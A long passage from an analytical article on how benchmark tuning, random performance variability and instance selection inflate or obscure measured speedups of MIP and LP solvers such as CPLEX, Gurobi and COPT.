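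MindOpt's developers sold a competing product and had an interest in showing what their add-on could do, but they published the settings, so anyone with CPLEX 12.9 can check most of the results. They also say that commercial solver teams had commonly tuned to benchmarks over the previous decade, and that CPLEX was a relative exception. If so, CPLEX may have had more to gain from late tuning than its rivals, whose default settings already included some of it.

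A similar experiment with a newer solver produced a smaller gain. Luo and colleagues let their agent tune COPT 8.1 separately for each of the 240 MIPLIB instances. Tuning each instance, including the agent's thinking time, could take at most ten times the default running time. The agent's settings were 1.58 times faster than the defaults. Two automated tuners that ignored the logs achieved speedups of 1.15 and 1.16 times, and random search achieved 1.06. Taking the best result from any method for each instance gives a speedup of 1.78 times. Since the agent ran each setting only once and kept the fastest, some of these gains may be luck.

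The comparison with the CPLEX result is uncertain because the time limit was 30 minutes instead of two hours and the search was short. Luo and colleagues found that the gain rose with difficulty, from 1.04 on instances that COPT solved in under a second to 2.16 on those it solved in 5 to 15 minutes, so the gain might have been larger with a longer limit.

A smaller gain on MIPLIB than on other collections would indicate that COPT's developers had already tuned its defaults to MIPLIB. The agent's speedup on MIPLIB fell between its speedups on CORAL, a mixed public collection (a factor of 1.40), and on a set of anonymous industrial instances (1.96). On two further sets, COPT solved almost nothing with any settings, and the gain was 1 to 2 per cent. There is no sign in these results that COPT's defaults fit MIPLIB unusually well, though a test on six very different collections would miss a moderate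 effect.

### How much of the gain carries over

Only part of the 2.7-fold gain is specific to the known instances, because some of what makes a solver faster on them also makes it faster on new ones. Tuning carries over well when new problems belong to the same family as the old ones, such as next week's delivery plan with the same model and new numbers. *ParamILS* (2014) reports average speedups of more than tenfold over CPLEX's defaults in some cases, measured on test instances not used in the search. *Automated Configuration of MIP solvers*, the website for the same line of research, mentions a factor of up to 50 for CPLEX.

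Other families gain less from tuning. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026), a language model wrote 40 instances of a facility-location problem, in which a planner chooses where to open sites. Tuning SCIP on these instances cut its average time by 16 per cent on 24 others from the same family. Tuning sometimes carries over even to quite different problems. The researchers chose the best of ten SCIP settings on generated instances of a graph problem, then applied it unchanged to 40 auction problems. SCIP solved 35 of these within ten seconds, compared with 14 on default settings. The chosen setting turned off cutting planes, which apparently suited both families.

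Tuning helps less on mixed collections of problems. Miltenberger tuned Gurobi on a sample of linear programs from Open Energy Transition's benchmark of energy-system models, which cut the average time on the sample from 42.29 seconds to 22.73, a speedup of 1.86. The same settings on all 48 linear programs cut the average only from 510.49 seconds to 447.24, a speedup of 1.14. Some models ran into the time limit and could not show an improvement, so 1.14 probably understates the speedup. Miltenberger considered the weaker result a sign of a good benchmark, because the models are too diverse for any single group of settings to suit them all. On a single family of MIP models from the same benchmark, tuning cut the average from 53.81 seconds to 7.3, although this was measured on the models used for the tuning.

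Xu, Hutter and colleagues found in *Hydra-MIP* that no single configuration is generally strong across a mixed collection of problems, so it is better to keep a portfolio of configurations and select one for each instance. This limits how much a solver can gain on MIPLIB through one fixed list of defaults. Large gains need something that distinguishes between instances, such as rules triggered by special structure or a stored list like the one for CPLEX 12.9. A solver's tuning factor therefore depends on how fine these distinctions are. A rule that recognizes scheduling problems with many equal machines will also help on new problems of that kind, while a rule that recognizes only fhnw-binpack4-48 will help only on a benchmark.

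### Hidden and reordered problems

Mittelmann, whose public tables let customers compare solvers for many years, has looked for tuning directly. Two of these benchmarks include 49 public linear programs and 16 that the solver developers do not have. In slides from March 2026, Mittelmann lists each solver's score on the public instances and on all 65. A score is the solver's average time divided by the fastest solver's.

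COPT was the fastest on both sets in the benchmark that requires an optimal corner of the feasible region. The scores are geometric means over 65 instances, of which 49 are public and 16 are hidden, so we can estimate the scores on the hidden instances from (score on all)⁶⁵ = (score on public)⁴⁹ × (score on hidden)¹⁶. These estimates ignore the ten seconds that Mittelmann adds to each time before averaging.

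| Solver | 49 public instances | All 65 | 16 hidden instances (estimated) | Hidden ÷ public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OptVerse | 1.45 | 1.76 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| XOPT | 4.15 | 6.63 | 28 | 6.7 |
| MOSEK | 5.95 | 7.49 | 15 | 2.5 |
| HiGHS | 17.0 | 17.1 | 17 | 1.0 |
| CLP | 27.3 | 27.4 | 28 | 1.0 |
| SoPlex | 116 | 94.1 | 50 | 0.4 |

Huawei's solver OptVerse was 45 per cent slower than COPT on the public instances and more than three times slower on the hidden ones. In a second benchmark, which doesn't require solutions to be corners of the feasible region, introducing the hidden instances raised OptVerse's score from 1.74 to 2.08 and XOPT's from 4.87 to 6.87. The scores of HiGHS, an open-source solver, barely changed in either benchmark.

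If the hidden instances were harder by the same factor for every solver, that factor would cancel in these scores, which are ratios to COPT. The last column would then show each solver's tuning factor divided by COPT's, so it would not measure tuning that COPT shares with its rivals.

But Mittelmann chose the hidden instances himself, and they may include more problems of a kind that COPT handles well. With only 16 of them, one instance on which a solver is 1,000 times slower than COPT raises its hidden score by about 54 per cent. MOSEK, a long-established Danish solver, lost slightly more ground than OptVerse, and SoPlex gained on COPT. Tuning alone would not predict this pattern. The time limit may explain SoPlex's result, because stopping a slow solver at the limit understates how slow it is on a hard instance. The table is consistent with tuning factors of two or more for some solvers,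 but also with a chance difference between two small sets.

For MIP, Mittelmann tries to detect tuning by shuffling the rows and columns of each MIPLIB instance. The problem stays mathematically the same, but a solver can no longer identify it by the order of its data. Mittelmann presented results on shuffled instances at the October 2025 conference of INFORMS, the American society for operations research, then shuffled the library again with a new random seed and reran the test.

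| Solver | October 2025 | Solved | Rerun | Solved | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptVerse | 117 s | 218 | 173 s | 210 | +48% |
| COPT | 133 s | 218 | 101 s | 219 | −24% |
| HiGHS | 880 s | 157 | 743 s | 162 | −16% |
| SCIP | 1,175 s | 128 | 1,003 s | 136 | −15% |

With the new order, OptVerse went from 12 per cent faster than COPT to 71 per cent slower. Every other solver in the table became faster, so the new order was not less favourable overall. One explanation is that OptVerse's developers had tuned it to the earlier shuffled instances. Those instances had been in use for some time when OptVerse arrived on 15 October, 24 days after COPT.

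However, at least some of the solvers in the rerun were newer versions than those in the first test, so COPT's gain may be ordinary progress. The rerun used COPT 8.0.3, OptVerse 2.0.1, SCIP 10.0 and HiGHS 1.13.0. Reordering also changes running times at random, even for an untuned solver. A clean test would run the same versions on many random orders of the library.

Shuffling cannot detect all tuning, either. It leaves the numbers of variables and constraints and the coefficients unchanged, so a solver that chooses its settings by these features would still recognize every instance. In his slides, Mittelmann warns of over-tuning with machine learning and describes benchmarks as vulnerable to AI unless the data are unknown to developers. He also planned to remove OptVerse from the tables because others cannot test it.

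### The 50-fold speedup for integer programs

Koch and colleagues measured their 50-fold MIP speedup on the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. The old solvers predate all three editions, although MIPLIB 2003 reused some older instances. The developers of the new solvers had known MIPLIB 2010 for about nine years. This is close to the unfavourable case in which *k*(old) is 1 and *k*(new) is larger. Koch and colleagues describe benchmarking as increasingly fierce, particularly until 2018. They grant that the comparison may overstate progress but don't estimate by how much.

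The experiment with CPLEX 12.9 allows a rough estimate of the general speedup. If the new solvers had a tuning factor of 2.7 and the old ones a factor of 1, the general speedup would be 50 / 2.7, or about 18. The annual gain over twenty years would fall from 22 per cent to 16, and the doubling time would rise from about 3.5 years to 4.8. Software would then have improved slightly less than hardware, for which Koch and colleagues measured a speedup of 20.

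This illustrates how much tuning might matter and is not an estimate of how much it did. Several differences suggest a smaller correction. The factor of 2.7 comes from settings chosen instance by instance, whereas Koch and colleagues ran every solver on its defaults, which are harder to fit to 240 separate instances. Some of the 2.7 would also carry over to similar problems, and that part is real progress. Finally, the CPLEX experiment covered all of MIPLIB 2017, while the 50-fold figure includes only instances that the old solvers could finish within a day. Those instances are mostly easier, and tuning helps less on easy instances.

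Other considerations suggest that tuning could produce a larger speedup. Changing the code can do more than changing the settings. Koch and colleagues also took the fastest of three modern solvers on each instance, so tuning by a single vendor could increase the measured speedup. And CPLEX with default settings could not solve 26 instances within the two-hour limit, so we don't know how much longer it would have needed on them.

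One result in the study is evidence against a large correction. Koch and colleagues found no significant difference between the speedups on MIPLIB 2010 and MIPLIB 2017 instances, although developers had had eight more years to tune to the older edition. If the tuning factor had kept growing through those years, the speedup on the older instances should have been visibly larger. The test is weak, since speedups vary enormously from instance to instance and the two editions differ in more than age, but it makes a tuning factor of five or ten hard to believe.

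A given gain from tuning makes up a larger share of the speedup measured over a short period. The 2.70-fold speedup on the MIPLIB 2010 benchmark set between 2011 and 2018 is about as large as the gain from the CPLEX settings, and the instances were public throughout. If the 2018 solvers had been tuned as thoroughly as the adapted CPLEX and the 2011 solvers hardly at all, the general speedup would have been about zero. That is implausible, given how many new methods the vendors added, but the published figures alone do not rule it out.

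Better default settings may also account for part of the measured speedup. Koch and colleagues concede that modern defaults are probably better tuned than those of 2001, so tuning both solvers by hand would help the old one more. Better defaults are as valuable as better algorithms to a user who never changes the settings. But they are mostly a one-time gain, which matters to a forecaster who wants to know how fast research produces new methods.

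### Private test sets

Vendors can answer that they do not develop on MIPLIB alone. IBM used 1,852 MIP instances to test CPLEX in 2010, and the owners of Xpress used 329. By 2013, Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling could compare CPLEX versions on 2,928 models. Version 8.0, from 2002, failed to solve 732 of them within 10,000 seconds, while version 12.5, from 2012, failed to solve 87. Gurobi (2019) described an internal library of more than 10,000 models from industry and academia. It used this library to check robustness and compare its own versions, and used public sets only to compare itself with competitors.

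A large test set protects well against narrow tuning. The hypothetical rule that made five instances 100 times faster raised the average on MIPLIB by 10 per cent, but would raise it by only 0.2 per cent on a collection of 10,000. A developer who judges features on the larger collection would have little reason to keep the rule. Miltenberger similarly warns customers that tuning on a few models can lead to over-tuning, whereas Gurobi's developers have tested the default settings on thousands.

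Annual gains are also similar on private and public sets, at 17 per cent on Achterberg and Wunderling's private models and 14 per cent on the public MIPLIB 2010 benchmark set. If tuning to MIPLIB had accounted for much of the progress, we would expect faster gains on the public set. But the two periods hardly overlap, and the larger gains on the private set, from 2002–2012, may simply reflect an earlier stage of the technology.

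A vendor's developers see its private test set every day and use it to decide which features to keep, so the set that protects against tuning to MIPLIB is itself a set of known instances. A tuning factor applies to it as well, though probably a smaller one. A vendor could measure this factor by testing old and new versions on models that customers sent in after the new version was finished. Outsiders cannot run this test or check what the set contains. Gurobi described its library in 2019 as coming from industry and academia, while its *How to Benchmark Optimization Solutions the Right Way* describes the same number of models as coming "directly from customer use cases".

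For a while, the public tables offered some check on vendors' claims because Mittelmann ran the solvers independently. IBM and FICO withdrew CPLEX and Xpress after a dispute with Gurobi in 2018. Gurobi left in August 2024 and MindOpt on 24 December 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

Gurobi's reasons were that many of the test sets were too small by current benchmarking standards, and that the administrators lacked the time and resources to check solutions and detect over-tuned solvers, especially those tuned with machine learning. The company later added that public results can mislead customers about performance on their own models and advised them to run their own tests.

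These are reasonable concerns, and Mittelmann shares the one about machine learning. Gurobi was also well ahead on default settings in December 2023, with 72.1 seconds against COPT's 126, so it does not seem to have left because it was losing. But it gave up a test controlled by others while keeping its own. Gurobi itself warns that vendors' benchmarks often rely on selected models and undisclosed assumptions. That caution also applies to its *unmatched performance* page, which reports an 84-fold MIP speedup since version 1.1 on the company's own test suite. The calculation counts each unsolved model as taking ten times the time limit, which can enlarge a speedup considerably.

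As a result, Mittelmann's tests on hidden and reordered instances no longer include any of the three MIP solvers behind the 50-fold figure. In March 2026, Mittelmann expected a new edition of MIPLIB to appear soon, which could fill part of the gap. Researchers could take two versions of a solver that both predate the new edition and compare the speedup between them on the new instances with the speedup on MIPLIB 2017. Both versions would have a tuning factor near 1 on the new instances, so the ratio of the two speedups would estimate how much tuning had contributed to the speedup on MIPLIB 2017. However, vendors' employees have helped to compile earlier editions, so the organizers would have to keep the new instances from them until both versions were final.

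## How much of a measured speedup is luck?

Even without any tuning, a solver can look faster on a benchmark library than it really is, because running times vary at random. Emilie Danna named this effect performance variability in a 2008 talk about 10teams, a sports-scheduling instance. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) describes her example. On a Linux computer, CPLEX 11 solved 10teams in 2,731 steps of the simplex method, without splitting it into subproblems. On an AIX computer, the same version needed 1,426 subproblems and 122,948 steps. The solve took 0.41 seconds on Linux and 41.39 seconds on AIX, according to *When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026).

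### How a trivial change redirects the search

A MIP solver makes most of its decisions by scoring the options and taking the best one, and ties are common. In the van problem, for example, if a large van cost €50 instead of €40, both types would cost €10 per pallet. The relaxed problem would then have two equally cheap corners, 2.6 large vans or 4⅓ small ones, each with a total cost of €130.

If the solver starts from 2.6 large vans, it splits the instance into two cases, one with at most 2 large vans and one with at least 3. In the first case, the simplex method moves to 2 large vans and 1 small one for €130. No plan can cost less, so the search ends after one split. If the solver starts from 4⅓ small vans, it passes through three more fractional plans and needs four splits to reach the same answer. A simplex code that breaks the tie by taking the first variable in the file will start from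 the other plan if someone swaps the two columns.

Large instances have many more such ties. Fischetti, Lodi and colleagues point out in *Improving branch-and-cut performance by random sampling* (2015) that the first relaxation often has many equally good answers, and that LP codes return an arbitrary one. The cutting planes, heuristics and choice of variable to split on all depend on that answer. Rounding errors can also create or break ties, and they differ between computers, which helps to explain Danna's example.

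Most solvers also use random numbers to break ties, and the user can change them through a setting called the seed. Both effects appear when Gurobi solves a small instance, glass4. Repeatedly moving the first constraint to the end of the file produced five versions of the same problem, with solve times from 4.0 to 45.8 seconds. Solving the original file with five different seeds gave times from 8.8 to 47.5 seconds. Two runs with the same file and seed took 19.58 and 19.51 seconds, so timing noise was not the source of the variation.

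### How large the swings are

In lecture slides on benchmarking, Berthold (2019), a developer at FICO, reported how Xpress performed on ten random orderings of each of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark instances. The running time varied by more than a factor of 2 on 118 instances and more than a factor of 10 on 30. One instance took 0.02 seconds in one order and hit the time limit in another. Yet the overall result differed by only 4 per cent between the best and the worst ordering, because good and bad luck mostly cancel over many instances.

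Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 MIPLIB 2017 instances, changing the seed and the order of rows and columns each time. Running times were stable on many instances but varied enormously on a minority, and neither size nor difficulty explained which. On neos-2624317-amur, most runs finished in well under a minute, while 11 were still unfinished after four hours. The instance neos-5045105-creuse was on MIPLIB's list of unsolved problems, but two of the 100 runs solved it, one in 123 seconds. Comparing that run with one still unfinished after four hours would show a speedup of at least 117 times, even though the program had not changed.

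Fischetti and colleagues found comparable variability in CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, although the unstable instances often differed from solver to solver. Variability also occurs outside MIP. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) examines SMT solvers (related to SAT solvers), which engineers use to check software. Shuffling the statements in a query made a small share of queries unstable in most categories, but more than 10 per cent in some.

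Koch and colleagues tested whether MIP solvers had become less variable since 2001. They took the instances that both old and new solvers could finish, generated ten random orderings of each, and counted the subproblems in each run. Their variability score is the standard deviation of this count divided by its mean, after adding 100 to every count to reduce the influence of very small searches. The average score was 0.138 for the old solvers and 0.070 for the new ones on a single thread. With eight threads, the new solvers scored 0.114.

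Better decision rules may explain part of the improvement. Lodi and Tramontani describe a change to CPLEX's rule for choosing which variable to split on. The change made CPLEX three times faster on models with no objective function and cut variability on those models by 36 per cent. But the instances that 2001 solvers could finish are mostly easy for 2020 solvers. If the new solvers need only a few subproblems, adding 100 to each count hides most of the variation, so the halving may overstate how much steadier solvers became on hard problems.

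### What luck can add to a speedup

If the average time on the library contains normally distributed (bell-shaped) noise, and every change to the code, useful or not, draws new noise independently, then the best and worst of ten draws lie about 3.08 standard deviations apart on average. Berthold's gap of 4 per cent therefore implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 per cent. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single gap, and the true value could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

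Now suppose a developer makes 20 changes that don't affect speed, one after another, and always keeps the version that measured fastest. Including the original, there are 21 equally good versions. The best of 21 measurements lies on average about 1.89 standard deviations from the mean, so the surviving version looks about 2.5 per cent faster than it is. The lucky gains from the 20 changes do not add up, because only the best measurement counts.

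The error would add up if the developer measured every change against a fresh run of the old version and summed the gains that looked positive. The 20 useless changes would then seem to give a total gain of about 15 per cent. A direct comparison of the first and last versions would reveal the error.

Luck can produce a much larger speedup when the best attempt is chosen separately for each instance. Averaging over 240 instances divides independent noise by √240 ≈ 15.5, so a standard deviation of 1.3 per cent in the average corresponds to about 0.2 in the logarithm of the time on a single instance. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. That is 1.54 × 0.2 ≈ 0.31 in log time, or a speedup of e^0.31 ≈ 1.36. The table extends both calculations to other numbers of attempts.

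| Equally good versions tried | Apparent gain, one version for the whole library | Apparent speedup, fastest version for each instance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.36 |
| 21 | 2.5% | 1.46 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 1.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 2.16 |

The first kind of luck can explain a claimed gain of 2 or 3 per cent, but no number of attempts would produce one close to 50-fold. It also seems too weak to explain OptVerse's 48 per cent slowdown on Mittelmann's newly shuffled instances, unless OptVerse's performance varies much more than Xpress's.

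The speedups in the last column are probably too low. On one instance in eight, Berthold saw run times differ tenfold across ten runs, which would almost never happen if the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. Lodi and Tramontani report a test by Mittelmann on the 87 benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2010. Taking the fastest of five extra seeds on each instance cut Gurobi's mean time from 43.7 seconds to 30.1 and CPLEX's from 50.6 to 29.9. Luck alone therefore gave speedups of 1.45 and 1.69, whereas the calculation above predicts 1.26 for five attempts. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* chose settings separately for each instance, so luck could account for a good part of its 2.7-fold gain.

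The same calculation shows how much the new virtual best solver of Koch and colleagues could have gained from having six attempts at each instance when the old one had two. If all attempts were equally good and differed only by luck, the new solver would have an advantage of 0.70 standard deviations. That is a factor of 1.15 if the standard deviation is 0.2, and 1.37 if it is 0.45, as CPLEX's result implies. Removing this advantage would lower the 50-fold speedup to between 36 and 43. The real correction is probably smaller, because the solvers also differ in their true strengths.

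A user can turn some of this luck into real speed by running several seeds at once and stopping when the first one finishes. Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026), in *To Race or Not to Race?*, calculated what such races would achieve from 101,615 recorded SCIP runs. With four seeds, the share of attempts that ended in a proof within four hours rose from 43.0 to 45.7 per cent. On the 113 instances that some seeds solved and others did not, it rose from 47.5 to 70.7 per cent. Processor time rose nearly fourfold.

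Actual races were less successful. On 130 instances with a two-hour limit, racing four seeds produced 73 proofs, the same as running one. Launching the three extra seeds only when an early warning sign appeared produced 77. This approach used the same seeds and started some of them later, so it should not have beaten the full race. The difference probably comes from conditions on the computers, such as programs competing for memory.

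### Separating luck from progress

The simplest remedy is to run each program several times. Gurobi tells its customers never to draw conclusions from a single run of each alternative. Under the assumptions above, the measured difference between two versions, each run once on the library, has a standard deviation of about 1.8 per cent. To detect a true gain of 1 per cent, a developer would need about 14 seeds per version, or 6,720 solves in total for 240 instances.

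According to Berthold, changing the seed produces less variation than reordering an instance's rows and columns, but random reordering slows solvers on average because it destroys useful structure in the file. He recommends cyclic shifts, which move a block of rows or columns from one end to the other and keep most of the order. FICO also changes its test seeds after each release, so that later versions are not measured against one version's lucky results on the old seeds.

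Larger test sets also help, but less than one might hope. Lodi and Tramontani, the latter then a CPLEX developer at IBM, ran CPLEX 12.5 with two different seeds on 3,121 models, and the solver took a different path on 2,264 of them. The average times were the same overall and differed by 1 per cent on models that took at least a second. On the 236 hardest models, the solver was 8 per cent slower with the second seed. Lodi and Tramontani concluded that even 3,000 models are too few to detect a 1 per cent improvement, and that a 10 per cent change on the hardest group could be pure noise.

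Significance tests estimate how often luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Berthold recommends two, both of which compare the programs on the same instances. For running times, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the instances by the factor separating the two times, then compares the summed ranks of the wins with those of the losses. One extreme instance therefore counts only as the top rank, which is useful because even real progress is uneven. In one upgrade Berthold describes, a solver became about 30 per cent faster overall on 87 instances, although roughly 40 per cent of them got slower and individual changes ranged from a 4-fold slowdown to a 45-fold speedup.

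For solved and unsolved instances, McNemar's test looks only at those on which the programs disagree. If the first program alone solves *b* instances and the second alone solves *c*, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 occurs by luck less than 5 per cent of the time. In the experiment with two CPLEX seeds, the first seed alone solved 35 models and the second alone solved 17. The statistic is 18² / 52 ≈ 6.2, which luck would produce only about once in 80 comparisons. A careless reader would conclude that the first seed is a better program. A likelier cause is that the test set contained only models that some earlier CPLEX run had solved, which favours the first seed if it was the default. Tests like these account for random noise, but not for a biased choice of instances.

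Another method, the bootstrap, measures how much a result depends on the particular instances in the library. The researcher repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing duplicates, and recomputes the result. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) proposes plotting the spread of these results alongside solver comparisons as a check on the test set.

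Some recent papers report results for several seeds, which shows how much the results depend on the seed. *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026) compares two ways of writing the same packing problem for Gurobi. Across five seeds, one formulation solved between 385 and 390 instances and the other between 406 and 413, so the ranking is the same whichever of the five seeds is used. *ORDO* (2026), which presents a method for reordering presolving steps, gives results for three seeds on 100 instances from each of six problem families. On one family the method cut the average time by 27, 19 and 34 per cent. It was faster with every seed, but a paper with only one seed could have reported a gain of either 19 or 34 per cent.

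Running many seeds on every instance takes a lot of compute, so Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues suggest using the extra runs on unstable instances. They trained a model to predict instability from an instance's structure and the first steps of the solve. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured variability on instances held out from training, which is good enough to decide where extra runs are most useful but not to replace them.

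Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender try to reduce the variability itself in *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026). Their method has SCIP compare several equally good answers to the first relaxation instead of accepting an arbitrary one. They tuned it on 20 instances, then tested it with fixed settings on 130 others, using up to 50 seeds each and the same seeds for standard SCIP. The version that pursued the five most promising answers at once finished 3,894 runs, compared with 3,792 for standard SCIP, and lowered median variability by 9 per cent on instances that standard SCIP solved reliably. But it used six processors and standard SCIP used one, so some of the gain may come from running five searches and keeping the first to finish.

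## How does the choice of problems to count change the speedup?

The choice of which problems to count can change the measured speedup between two solvers as much as years of development. Koch and colleagues measured a 50-fold speedup for MIP, but only on instances that both the old and the new solvers could finish within a day. On the whole MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, with unfinished runs counted as taking the full time limit, the same solvers show a 37-fold speedup with a limit of one hour per instance and a 335-fold speedup with a limit of 24 hours.

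### Choosing problems that were slow for the old solver

Studies of solver progress often report a second, larger speedup for hard problems. CPLEX's average speedup between 1997 and 2002 was 12, but it was 528 on the instances that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Between 2002 and 2012 the average was 4.71, but the speedup was as much as 78.6 on instances that were challenging for the 2002 version.

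Much of this difference is real, because hard instances leave more room for improvement. But choosing instances because the old solver was slow on them can also produce a speedup where there was no progress. Suppose two solvers are equally good, and each has an equal chance of taking 10 or 1,000 seconds on any instance, independently of the other. The four possible pairs of times are then equally likely.

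| Old solver | New solver | Speedup | Keep if the old solver took 1,000 s | Keep if either took 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | 1 | dropped | dropped |
| 10 s | 1,000 s | 0.01 | dropped | kept |
| 1,000 s | 10 s | 100 | kept | kept |
| 1,000 s | 1,000 s | 1 | kept | kept |
| **Geometric mean** | | **1** | **10** | **1** |

Keeping only the instances on which the old solver was slow makes the new one look ten times faster, because the rule keeps the old solver's unlucky runs and drops the new solver's. Keeping the instances on which either solver was slow treats the two alike and removes the false gain. A user whose solver is slow on an instance would still get a tenfold speedup on average by switching to the other solver, whichever one they started with.

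Achterberg and Wunderling used the symmetric rule in their 2013 analysis of CPLEX. For example, their group of models that took at least 100 seconds contains every model on which any compared version took that long and at least one version finished within the time limit. For versions ten years apart, the two rules probably select nearly the same models, since few models can have been slow for the 2012 version and fast for the 2002 one. The choice of rule matters more when the true difference in speed is small, as it is between successive releases or rival products.

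A rough calculation suggests how large the false speedup can be. Suppose the logarithm of the running time varies across instances with a standard deviation of *S*, and each solver adds its own independent deviation with a standard deviation of σ. Among the tenth of instances that are slowest for the old solver, its own deviation then averages 1.75 σ² / √(*S*² + σ²). If *S* = 2.5, so that instances typically differ from the average by a factor of about 12, and σ = 0.45, the value implied by CPLEX's results with different seeds, the false speedup is 1.15. With σ = 1, which may be more realistic for solvers that differ a lot, it is 1.9. Real running times have more extreme values than this model allows, so the false speedup could be larger. Even so, most of the 528-fold speedup must be genuine progress on those instances, though it is a poor guide to the speedup on a typical instance.

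Comparisons of other kinds of solver also use one-sided rules. In a 2017 talk on problems with nonlinear constraints, GAMS, a company that makes software for writing optimization models, dropped the instances that the oldest version of each solver had finished within 60 seconds. It also considered only the 881 instances that the library listed as solved.

For MIP, Koch and colleagues came close to the symmetric rule. They dropped an instance as too easy only if the old solvers finished it in under ten seconds and the new ones in under one second. This removed 19 instances. Because the study counts any time below one second as one second, none of the 19 could have shown a speedup above 10. Adding them to the 105 instances behind the headline figure would lower the average from 50 to between 27 and 39. The lower average is more relevant to a company that solves thousands of small models a day,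 while a forecaster interested in what solvers make possible has reason to ignore such instances.

Rounding shorter times up to one second also hides progress. Several instances took the old solvers as long as 6,000 seconds and the new ones a second or less, and the rounded times don't show how much less.

### Problems the old solver never finished

The 50-fold speedup is based on only 105 of the 339 MIP instances in the study, because the old solvers failed on the others. In the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 of the 240 instances could not be solved by any old solver, even with 24 hours on a modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these 149 and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes.

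Statisticians call such measurements censored, because the experimenter knows only that the true time is longer than the limit. The experimenter can either enter the time limit as if the solver had finished then or leave the instance out. Both methods understate the speedup if hard instances gained the most. In an invented example, the old solver needs 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million seconds on three instances, and the new one needs 10, 100 and 1,000.

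| Time limit | Speedup if unsolved instances count at the limit | Speedup on instances that both solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 s | 46 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 s | 464 | 316 |
| none | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives a speedup of 830 on the 149 instances, and the true figure must be higher because the old solvers would have needed more than 24 hours on each. Koch and colleagues nevertheless call such a figure misleading, because a researcher can produce almost any speedup by adding instances that the old solvers can't finish and raising the time limit. A penalty for unsolved instances raises the speedup further. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold speedup and the 149 newly solvable instances separately, and say that the 50-fold figure considerably understates progress.

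More time would not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 instances took them between 2 and 24 hours. If every further 12-fold increase in time let them solve another 14, solving half of those still unsolved would take more than a million years. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows why an average speedup that includes these instances would have little practical meaning for users, who can now solve problems they could not solve before.

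The speedup measured on an instance depends on which part of its history the comparison covers. When zib03, a linear program with 29 million variables, became public in January 2008, no solver could handle it. CPLEX solved it in April 2009, taking 139 days. Newer programs on a larger machine needed 16.5 hours, a speedup of 200 within ten years, hardware included. A speedup since 2008 can't be calculated, because there is no running time from that date. Koch and colleagues describe this as a common pattern, especially for MIP. New algorithms first make an instance solvable, then algorithms and hardware both speed it up until it is easy, and after that any further gains come mostly from hardware.

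Koch and colleagues point out that people write models that current solvers can handle, so libraries underrepresent harder ones. For example, a planner who could not solve an hourly model in 2001 might have settled for a daily one, and a library could have collected only the daily one. Libraries from 2003 or 2010 are therefore likely to miss some of the problems on which later solvers improved most.

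The claim that a 50-fold speedup understates progress is convincing for the problems in MIPLIB 2017. It is less certain for problems in general, because the benchmark set includes only instances that some solver could finish in 2017. Tuning can also make an instance solvable without general progress, as the special CPLEX settings for fhnw-binpack4-48 showed.

### Measuring runs that do not finish

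Another way to deal with the time limit is to score the plans a solver finds, which count even if the run doesn't finish. GAMS's *Expanding the focus introducing the MIPfeas benchmark* (2026) scores how quickly a solver finds good plans, whether or not it proves them optimal. The score is the average penalty over a ten-minute run. The penalty is 2 until the solver finds its first plan. After that, for positive costs, it is the difference between the current plan's cost and the optimal cost, divided by the current plan's cost. In the van problem, where the best plan costs €110, a plan costing €120 has a penalty of 10/120, or 0.083. A solver that finds this plan after 60 seconds and the best one after 300 scores (60 × 2 + 240 × 0.083 + 300 × 0) / 600, or about 0.23.

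Progress can look very different on this measure. On the same model of graphics processor, the average score of cuOpt, NVIDIA's open-source solver, improved tenfold between March and October 2026, from 0.0887 to 0.0088, while the number of instances it solved to proven optimality rose only from 60 to 86 out of 233. Counting only finished runs would have missed most of the gain. However, GAMS changed parts of the test set-up between the two rounds and used the same public instances each time, so some of the improvement may come from those changes or from tuning to those instances.

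### How the makers of MIPLIB choose problems

Researchers have replaced the MIPLIB library about every seven years since 1996, largely because solvers outgrow it. The benchmark set of MIPLIB 2010 had 87 instances. In November 2011, Gurobi solved 78 of them on a single processor thread and CPLEX solved 73, according to Mittelmann. By September 2017 both solved all 87, so the count could no longer measure progress. When the wider library appeared, nobody had solved 134 of its instances, and 70 of those were still open at the end of 2018. Gleixner and colleagues write that the benchmark set no longer sufficiently reflected the frontier of new challenges.

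For the next edition, a committee of 21 people, including developers of nine solvers, asked for new instances in November 2016. They received 3,670 and added 2,051 that people had submitted for the 2010 edition. The table shows how many remained after each step.

| Step | Instances left |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 5,721 |
| Remove instances that simple clean-up solves or turns into linear programs | 5,666 |
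| Thin out large groups of similar instances | 2,182 |
| Select a varied library | 1,065 |
| Keep those suitable for timing solvers | 499 |
| Select the benchmark set | 240 |

The committee did most of the selection by writing and solving integer programs. It described every instance by 105 features, such as size and constraint types, and grouped similar instances into clusters. It then used a MIP solver to pick as many instances as possible without letting any cluster dominate. The committee also set quotas. For example, no more than five instances could come from one group of closely related models, and no more than 5 per cent of the library could come from a programming contest that had supplied 988 submissions.

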